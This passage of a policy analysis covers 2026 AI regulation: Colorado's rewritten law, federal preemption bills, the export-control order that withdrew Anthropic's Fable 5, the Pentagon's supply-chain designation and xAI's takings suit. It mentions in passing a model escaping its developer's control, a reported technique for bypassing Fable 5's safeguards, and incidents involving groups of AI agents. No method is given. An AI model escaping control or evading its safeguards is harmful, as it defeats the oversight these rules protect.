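Supporters of the change say Colorado fixed a badly drafted law before it could do damage. In his 2025 AEI article, Rinehart already blamed the law's "flawed construction" for the debate over rewriting it. He quoted Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, who mocked a clause that exempted calculators and spellcheckers unless they became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

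The clause makes some sense, because even a simple spreadsheet that scores loan applicants can discriminate. But it left ordinary businesses unsure which of their tools they had to assess. The new law is clearer, exempting spreadsheets only if they use no machine learning and a person has to do the analysis.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) also defends the change, as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That description fits the new definitions better than the new duties, which require companies to explain individual outcomes but no longer require them to check whether outcomes differ between groups.

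Critics object most to losing that check. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the duty of care, risk programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general among the "important safety and testing requirements" the state removed.

Suppose an employer's software accepts 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group but 200 of 1,000 equally qualified applicants from another. Under the new law, all 1,500 rejected applicants should receive an explanation and can ask for human review. But each learns only about their own case, so none can see the gap between the groups. The old law required the employer to look for this kind of problem in an annual assessment. Applicants who suspect discrimination can still sue under general discrimination law, and complying with the new law is no defence.

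Complaints about the law's drafting are a better reason to narrow its definitions than to drop the assessments. Colorado could have covered fewer systems and still required companies to assess them. Cost is a stronger argument for dropping the assessments, but the 2024 law never took effect, so nobody knows how much they would have cost or how much discrimination they would have caught.

### What happened to companies that prepared

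An employer that prepared for the 2024 law would have listed its AI systems, drafted notices, set up a risk programme and begun assessing each system. Suppose this cost $300,000, including $100,000 for the list and notices, which are mostly still useful under the new law. The other $200,000 paid for a programme and assessments that Colorado no longer requires, and a competitor that waited would not have spent it.

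The loss would usually be smaller than $200,000, because testing software for discrimination lowers the risk of a lawsuit and a company can use a NIST-based programme in other states. California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), so some of the work may be useful there.

There is little evidence that companies prepared for the law. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Law Delay Keeps Employers Guessing What’s Ahead* (2025) described Colorado as a major focus for employers across the country preparing for laws on AI in hiring, and said the delay left them in "compliance limbo". There seems to be no public estimate of what they spent. The stranded investment is therefore inferred from what the law required, and it may be small because officials had been promising changes since June 2024.

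That promise gave companies a reason to wait. Suppose preparing early costs an employer $200,000, while rushing at the last minute costs $260,000 but is only necessary if the duties survive. With a one in four chance of repeal, waiting costs $195,000 on average, so an employer that saw those odds would save money by waiting. The same is true for any employer that puts the chance of repeal above about 23%. If most employers wait, few are ready when the deadline approaches, and the case for another delay gets stronger. A government can therefore weaken a rule long before repealing it, by letting companies expect the repeal.

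The long lead time also made the law easier to remove. It gave the businesses that expected to pay for compliance two years to organise against the law. Social Security survived partly because its pensioners defended it, but Colorado's law had no such beneficiaries, since no applicant had yet received a notice or won an appeal under it.

### Businesses ask for a promise that binds

By October 2026, business groups were asking Colorado for more certainty about the replacement law. The attorney general's draft rules kept the 1 January 2027 start date. His department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

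The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, replied that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on the Chamber's behalf for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. If the department lacked the power to grant that, the Chamber wanted it to write the promise of leniency into the rules. EPIC and two other advocacy groups pressed for stronger rules in the same round of comments.

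The Chamber's request is reasonable as far as timing goes. With a fixed period for compliance, companies would know when they had to be ready, and the state could still tighten the law later. The fixed period would help companies much less if they expected the legislature to use the extra year to loosen the law again.

### A law about consumer decisions

Both Colorado laws cover decisions such as who gets a job or a loan, not catastrophic risks such as a model helping someone build a weapon. A person rejected by a biased system can ask for a review or sue, and the legislature can restore the old duties if discrimination gets worse, but none of these steps would undo a catastrophe.

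California's SB 53 may also be politically easier to keep than Colorado's 2024 law. The Colorado law would have imposed costs on employers, lenders, hospitals and many other businesses, which gave it a broad range of opponents. SB 53 places a light burden on a handful of frontier AI developers. But those developers are rich and have a great deal at stake.

The Justice Department's equal protection argument depended on how Colorado's law treated discrimination, so it would not apply to a rule requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities. xAI's arguments about free speech and interstate trade could apply to a wider range of AI laws, including some safety laws. Colorado's repeal left those arguments undecided.

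## The federal AI bills of 2026, from a three-year freeze to a minimum standard

In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives proposed having independent auditors check how the largest AI developers manage catastrophic risk, in exchange for barring states from regulating how anyone develops an AI model for three years. By November one of the two, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, had written a revised bill that would instead set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. Congress has passed neither version.

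### Federal audits in exchange for three years without state rules

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) was a discussion draft that its sponsors published for comment on 4 June, the same day as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan wrote the draft with Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the 2025 ban on state AI laws. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan agreed after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

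The federal duties would have applied mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. Each would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, for example by helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Companies would have had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 15 days.

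They would also have had to hire a licensed auditor to judge whether they had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would have licensed the auditors, and its budget would have risen from $15 million to $100 million a year.

In return, no state could have kept or passed a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still have enforced general laws and regulated what happens once a model is in use. Their attorneys general could also have enforced the new federal duties.

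The override of state law, the audit requirement and CAISI's new legal basis would all have ended three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The override would have taken effect as soon as the bill became law, but companies would have had up to a year to publish their first plans.

*Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) defends a temporary override on the grounds that an end date forces Congress to stay engaged and to reconsider the technology and the court decisions. A three-year limit also partly answers Bullock's objection to the ten-year ban, which was that nobody could sensibly divide authority over AI a decade ahead.

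The federal government might also oversee AI developers better than the states. Bullock points out that under Illinois's new audit law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for those auditors. Auditors would therefore compete for clients by being undemanding. Under the federal draft, CAISI could have set rules on conflicts of interest and revoked licences. California has a similar problem with SB 53, since xAI complies by publishing a brief, general account of how it manages risk, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. But the federal draft did not make clear what would happen to a company whose auditor found its precautions inadequate.

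A three-year freeze is short by investors' standards. Suppose a developer spends two years building a data centre and needs five more to earn the money back. A freeze that began on the first day of construction would cover only one of those five years. It would better protect a company that trains a model in six months and recovers the cost within two years.

### The meaning of "specifically regulating"

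Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" three state laws on frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It named only two other laws that the draft would override: a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video.

Bullock thinks courts would have gone further. No federal statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so he compares it with wordings that courts have interpreted. Some statutes override any state law "relating to" a subject, which can include a law that merely refers to it. The federal law on junk email overrides only state laws that "expressly" regulate the subject, so a court looks at the state law's wording. The draft's phrase falls between the two. Bullock expects courts to consider what a state law does in practice,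 because otherwise a state could avoid the override by careful wording.

The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California regulated how slaughterhouses treated animals that could not walk and banned the sale of meat from those animals. The Court held that federal law overrode even the sales ban, because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses.

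The same test could have determined whether the draft overrode state laws on chatbots for children. Suppose a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm. If a company can comply by filtering the chatbot's replies, the law regulates a product in use, and the draft would have left it in place. If only retraining the model works, the law in effect regulates development, and the draft would probably have overridden it. The result could differ from one model to the next. Bullock counts Idaho's chatbot law among these doubtful cases.

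He thinks several other laws would almost certainly have fallen, including Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions, and Colorado's replacement AI law, which the governor had signed three weeks before the draft appeared.

Some commentators read the clause as covering only the three frontier laws and others like them. Bullock would accept that as a fair exchange, and he suggested that the sponsors amend the text to say so. In 2025 he had argued that Congress should override state law only on the subjects its own rules cover. For example, a federal law on frontier safety might replace state laws on frontier safety, but not state laws on self-driving cars. The June draft failed this test because its audits covered catastrophic risk at a few large companies, while its override covered the development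 of any AI model by anyone.

### How a three-year freeze could last longer

Bullock worries less about existing state laws than about the ones states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He expects the risks to grow with the technology, making stronger laws politically possible. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so he warns that the draft could lock in a "good-but-ultimately-inadequate" framework indefinitely.

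The end date would not have removed this danger. In 2029 the industry would have wanted to renew the override, and people worried about catastrophic risk would have wanted to renew the audits. Letting everything lapse would have disappointed both groups, and changing the terms would have required them to reach a new agreement. The easiest course would have been to renew the 2026 bargain unchanged, as Congress has repeatedly done with its bans on spaceflight rules and internet taxes.

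Under another clause, if a company gave CAISI information about an activity for CAISI's general work, no level of government could have used that information to regulate the activity. Companies share more under such a guarantee, but it also makes it harder for governments to act on new evidence.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). That fairly describes the draft's effect on the states, but the federal Commerce Department could still have raised the minimum quality of companies' risk plans by regulation. Haworth also said the public would get "nothing in return", which overlooks the audits.

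A weak law can also leave Congress less willing to act again. Hashim (2026) made this argument in October in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, about a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim considered the draft much weaker than Trahan and Obernolte's proposals and feared it would forestall stronger regulation as the risks grew.

But Bullock notes that waiting for a better law has a downside too, since the executive branch meanwhile deals with dangerous models case by case, as it did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5. He judged the draft harmful on balance because of its override, but he wanted the sponsors to narrow the override rather than abandon the bill.

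### The FRONTIER Act's narrower but open-ended override

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), left out the draft's provisions on schools, jobs and research. Its duties increase with the developer's size, measured over the previous three years.

| Who has trained a frontier model | Main duties |
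|---|---|
| Any developer | Report on each new model and on safety incidents |
| A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish a risk plan and pay for a yearly audit of compliance with it |
| A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its precautions are adequate |

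Section 9(b) barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reports. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI. The Texas and Colorado laws would probably have survived, because neither is about catastrophic risk.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The word "new" made the clause's effect on these laws uncertain. If "new" meant duties that states adopted after the federal law, California could have kept enforcing SB 53. If it meant duties beyond the federal ones, California could not have enforced any part of SB 53 that federal law did not also require.

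The July override was much closer to the matching principle that Bullock had recommended. States would have lost fewer powers, but the override had no end date. The match was also imperfect, because a company that had trained a frontier model but spent only $900 million on AI development in three years would have needed no risk plan or audit under federal law, and no state could have newly required either.

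Under the bill, the Commerce Department had to review the minimum requirements for risk plans every year and could make them stricter through the usual process of publishing a proposal and taking comments. It could also raise the computing and spending thresholds, which would exempt more companies, but it could not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the federal rules.

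The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model or its use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court.

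This was a promise of procedural stability. The government could stop a dangerous model, but companies would know on what grounds and for how long. To secure that promise, the bill barred every federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on those grounds in any other way. No other law would count as permission to do so unless it expressly mentioned this section of the bill. A later Congress could still grant a broader power by including such a mention.

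In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### Trahan turns to a federal minimum

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill, but had not released the full text by the end of the month. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the revised bill turns Section 9(b) into floor preemption, so state laws more protective than the federal bill would still apply.

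Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups had asked for this in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, which called for a strong federal minimum standard that states could add to. The groups cited that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents, and accounts from several whistleblowers, as evidence that the most advanced systems pose a substantial risk of catastrophe.

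The change matters mostly for strict state laws. A state with weaker rules could not excuse a developer from its federal duties in any case, because those duties apply wherever the developer operates. This gives some security to a company that spends on safety, because no state can let a cheaper rival skip the same work. Congress could still lower the minimum for everyone.

The industry gets less from a minimum standard, because states can keep adding requirements. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, wants one national standard. Its chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

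A federal minimum could still reduce the patchwork if Congress sets it high enough to satisfy most states. In the earlier example, a company pays $4 million to comply with twenty states' laws. If sixteen of those states decide that the federal rules are enough and repeal their own, the company pays $800,000 for the other four, plus the cost of complying with the federal rules.

### One state law under four versions

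Suppose a state passes a law in 2027 that regulates anyone who trains a frontier model. Before releasing the model, the developer must have an outside laboratory test whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. The law also bars the developer from releasing a model that gives such help.

| Federal measure, if it were in force | The outside test | The ban on dangerous releases | When the state could recover a lost power |
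|---|---|---|---|
| House ban of 2025 | The state cannot enforce it | The state cannot enforce it | After ten years |
| June 2026 draft | The state cannot enforce it | Doubtful | After three years |
| July 2026 bill | The state cannot enforce it | It probably survives | Only if Congress changes the law |
| November 2026 revision | It survives if it is more protective than federal law | It survives on the same condition | No stricter law is lost |

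The ban on dangerous releases might not have remained valid under the June draft because two of the draft's clauses conflicted. One let states regulate deployment, but the other defined "development" to include deciding, before deployment, whether a model is safe enough to deploy. A court would have had to decide which clause applied.

The July bill would have overridden state requirements for outside tests, but not a plain state ban on releasing a dangerous model. A state could therefore have punished a developer for the release but could not have required the test that would reveal the danger beforehand. State attorneys general could have requested the federal assessments as other evidence, but those covered only the largest developers.

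The test should survive under the November revision, since it would apply to every frontier developer and not just the largest. Another state's law would be harder to classify if it required the same test but let developers that pass it skip the yearly federal audit, because it would be stricter in one respect and weaker in another. A court could strike out the exemption and keep the test, or it could compare the state and federal rules as a whole. Companies will want the final text to make clear which approach applies.

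### Bills that would let the government go further

Two other proposals would give the federal government more power to tighten AI rules. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, announced the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, introduced the MONITOR Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare both with Trahan's revision in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) and report that none of the three overrides stronger state laws.

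Trahan's version sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards before release or internal use. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and set a required level of human oversight, so CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

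These powers would let regulators respond to discoveries that nobody anticipated when Congress passed the law. They would also leave investors less certain about what a company will have to do. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. A long delay gives companies time to prepare, but it also gives opponents time to weaken the law, as they did in Colorado.

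### December 2026 and the life of a promise to investors

None of these bills is close to passing. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues note that Democrats will then take control of Congress. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined her revision.

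Congress could still override state law. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would do so and would also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Trahan herself accepted an override in June, so Congress could strike a similar bargain even with a Democratic majority.

If Congress had enacted the ten-year ban in July 2025, its supporters would have lost control of the legislature after 18 months. That alone would probably not have ended the ban, because President Trump could have vetoed a repeal until January 2029. If the next president and Congress had then repealed it, the ban would have lasted about three and a half years. An investor in 2025 could have been fairly confident that the ban would last that long, but would have had to guess the results of later elections to value the remaining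 years.

The ban on state laws would not have stopped the federal government from imposing its own requirements. By December 2026 the Trump administration was in effect requiring developers to get approval before releasing advanced models, and it had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A company that invested in 2025 because it expected light rules would have faced both requirements while the ban was still in force.

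## Sudden federal action against one AI company

The federal government acted abruptly against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, twice in 2026. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude. In June the Commerce Department complained that Anthropic's newest public model, Fable 5, had too few restrictions, and forced the company to withdraw it for more than two weeks. Both times, officials relied on laws that Congress had passed before such models existed.

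### The order that withdrew Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States, among them Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

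Export controls require companies to get a licence before they send certain sensitive goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company at once by sending it an "is informed" letter, without writing a general rule or taking public comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had regularly used these unpublished letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The department had never used one to bar foreigners everywhere from a product.

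The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The Harvard Law Review found it odd to cite a rule about particular countries for an order that covered every foreign national.

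The department also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that letting customers use software remotely was not an export. The House had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought the department lacked this power. Even so, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal basis at least plausible.

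### The security reason and Anthropic's reply

The letter did not explain the danger in any detail. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's account, saying that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that this made a "cyber weapon" usable. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it had refused. Sacks described the order as a last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

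Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow technique that turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without any such technique. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that requiring this of everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

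Outsiders could not judge who was right because the government published neither the order nor its evidence. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's concern some factual basis, but the digital-rights group EFF objected that other models with similar abilities faced no export controls. Ten days before the letter, the president had signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on new models, so developers had little reason to expect a compulsory withdrawal.

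### How access returned

Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue, and it chose to negotiate. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 unavailable. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, DW reports, Anthropic agreed among other things to look for security risks and deal with them. Fable 5 went back online on 1 July.

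The only lawsuit Mayer Brown mentions came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a software company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, but even a short order can do most of its damage before a court can rule on it.

The order also affected companies that had not received one themselves. On 26 June, at the government's request, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners. The developer called this a short-term step while the government worked out a "repeatable process" for future releases.

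### Why the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

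In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its limits on use.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon made formal designations on 3 March under two procurement laws.

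Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, also wrote the memo justifying the designations. He argued that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations and could change how its models behaved. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that might withdraw support in the middle of a mission, but the Pentagon could have addressed this by buying from another company, which Anthropic had offered to help it do.

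### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained her ruling on the other law in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals court's 2–1 decision.

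| Issue | California court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, even with good motives |
| Whether Anthropic fits | No, because it stated its limits openly | Yes, because it shapes each new model through training |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to a hearing | Harmless, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond |
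| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | Anthropic lost the work because it refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation cancelled | Designation upheld |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with how Lin had applied the narrower definition. The judges disagreed more directly about the government's motives. Lin pointed out that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. She thought a government that really feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating. She also found that Anthropic could not access or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

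The appeals court answered that the Pentagon would eventually need newer versions, and Anthropic would train those. It also accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. This is the most worrying consequence for AI safety, because a developer might drop a limit it considers necessary.

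Anthropic had estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Lin's ruling removed most of these measures, including the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no basis in law. The designation that the appeals court upheld still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November.

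### Strict rules and arbitrary action

Some of the sharpest criticism of the Fable order came from people who want light regulation. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, published two days after the order, called this use of export controls "arbitrary" and "unexplained" and compared it to a sword hanging over every AI company. It was written by Adam Thierer, who had argued for the ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. They expected developers to delay new models because nobody knew what would trigger similar action.

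Chilson and Thierer oppose requiring developers to get a licence before they release a model, while Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but all three asked for a statute with clear standards and an open procedure. Bullock, who favours stronger federal safety rules than Thierer does, thinks the order was a serious problem even if the danger justified it, because the government had to improvise with powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process.

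People who disagree about how strict the rules should be can therefore agree that companies should know what the rules are. This matters for safety as well as investment, as the numerical example from the beginning shows. A firm can spend 100 on a project that will earn 130, or only 20 if the government shuts it down. Suppose the chance of a shutdown is 0.3, and safeguards that cost 10 would cut that chance to 0.05 if the government published its test for shutdowns and applied it consistently.

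| How the government decides | Expected earnings without safeguards | Expected earnings with safeguards, after paying for them |
|---|---|---|
| By a published test | 97 | 114.5 |
| On grounds the firm cannot predict | 97 | 87 |

If the test is published, the firm buys the safeguards and goes ahead with the project. If the firm cannot predict the grounds for a shutdown, the safeguards do nothing to prevent one, so it buys none and abandons the project. Even a very strict published test can produce the better result, as long as firms can meet it at a reasonable cost.

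When a government acts arbitrarily, friends in office may protect a firm better than its safeguards do. The main Philippine telephone company similarly depended on its owners' ties to the president. It is hard to prove that hostility to Anthropic influenced the Fable order, and the government had a security reason for it. But Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company, which gave other developers reason to think that good relations with the government matter.

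### What would have reduced the uncertainty

A ban on state AI laws would not have affected either action, since both came from the federal executive. Trade associations seem to have recognised that the states were not the only danger. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that CCIA, which wants Congress to override state AI laws, joined a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

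A general promise by Congress not to tighten AI rules would also have been a poor remedy. Officials could still have used their national security powers unless the promise removed them, and without those powers the government could not have stopped a model that really was helping people attack hospitals or power grids.

A statute with criteria, notice and review would have done more, though it might not have kept Fable 5 online. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would allow a provisional suspension longer than the 18-day Fable order. But Anthropic could have demanded a hearing on whether the technique posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as the bill requires for a suspension. Other developers would have learned what kind of flaw justifies one.

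The Commerce Department could have provided some of this without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials have identified the technical features that worry them, they could publish an export control that applies to every developer's models. This would take longer than sending a private letter, so in an emergency the department might need to act first and publish the rule afterwards.

The Pentagon case shows that a written procedure is not enough. The law that Lin applied already required the secretary to determine that no milder measure would work, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. She found that he had asserted that no milder measure would work without supporting it, and had not told Congress which ones he had considered. The other law required advance notice, but the appeals court excused the lack of it because Anthropic had responded afterwards and failed to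 change the officials' minds. If officials can skip a hearing and then cite that kind of failure as an excuse, the right to a hearing gives investors little security.

A law on dangerous models also would not have settled the argument over military contracts. The Pentagon is a customer, and no reasonable procedure would force it to buy a product whose terms it rejects. Congress could still amend the supply-chain laws to state that openly refusing a contract term does not make a company a security risk. Under that rule, Anthropic would have lost the Pentagon's business, which it was prepared to do, but would not have been labeled a supply-chain risk.

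## Claims for compensation when AI rules tighten

A government that has to pay for the losses a new rule causes can still adopt the rule but has a reason to hesitate. The savings-bank buyers in *Winstar* could claim payment because regulators had signed contracts with them. A company without such a contract may still have a claim under constitutional protections for private property or, if it has invested abroad, under an investment treaty.

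### xAI's claim that disclosure takes its property

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, including where the data came from, how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how they cleaned it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models released since January 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries. xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited summary the next day.

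A trade secret is information that its owner takes care to hide and that is valuable because competitors do not know it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take without payment. xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the company's choice of sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods are trade secrets, that publishing them would destroy their value, and that California offers nothing in return.

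AI companies rely heavily on trade secrets. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright requires a human author, whereas a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, come from a mathematical process. Patents do not cover abstract ideas, which can include a new algorithm. Secrecy is therefore often the only legal protection left, and a rule requiring disclosure can end it.

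### How a court decides whether a rule takes property

If the rule removes all economically beneficial use of the property, the government must normally compensate the owner. If some value remains, the court weighs three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations the owner relied on when investing, and the "character" of the government's action. The last factor concerns how closely the rule resembles an outright seizure, though Musser calls its meaning "often mysterious".

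Suppose a developer's secret method of filtering data is worth $50 million because rivals lack it. A rule that made the developer publish the whole method would reduce that value to nothing. A rule that made it disclose enough for rivals to copy part of the method might leave $35 million, and a court would then weigh the three factors, with no fixed percentage of lost value to guide it. If the developer had to disclose only that it filters its data, it might lose nothing.

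xAI argues that AB 2013 fails both tests. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of nobody who has won a trade-secret case on the first. The closest precedent is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. One of the two judges in the majority thought disclosure wiped out the property. The other thought the wipeout test applied only to land, and reached the same result through *Penn Central*.

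The argument about expectations matters most for later AI rules. xAI says it began developing its trade secrets in early 2023, a year before legislators introduced AB 2013, and expected them to receive the usual legal protection. Hattingh replies that states have long required companies to disclose information such as the chemicals in cleaning products. AI regulation was just beginning in 2023, so a developer could not reasonably have assumed that none would follow. But the law also covers models released before it passed. In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) thinks this could strengthen xAI's claim.

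The two sides also disagree about who benefits from disclosure. xAI says competitors would benefit most, because consumers can't judge a model by its datasets. CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders can't check whether this was done without disclosure. That is a good reason to want information about training data, but a high-level summary may not show whether a developer removed the dangerous material.

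### The ruling of 4 March 2026 and the appeal

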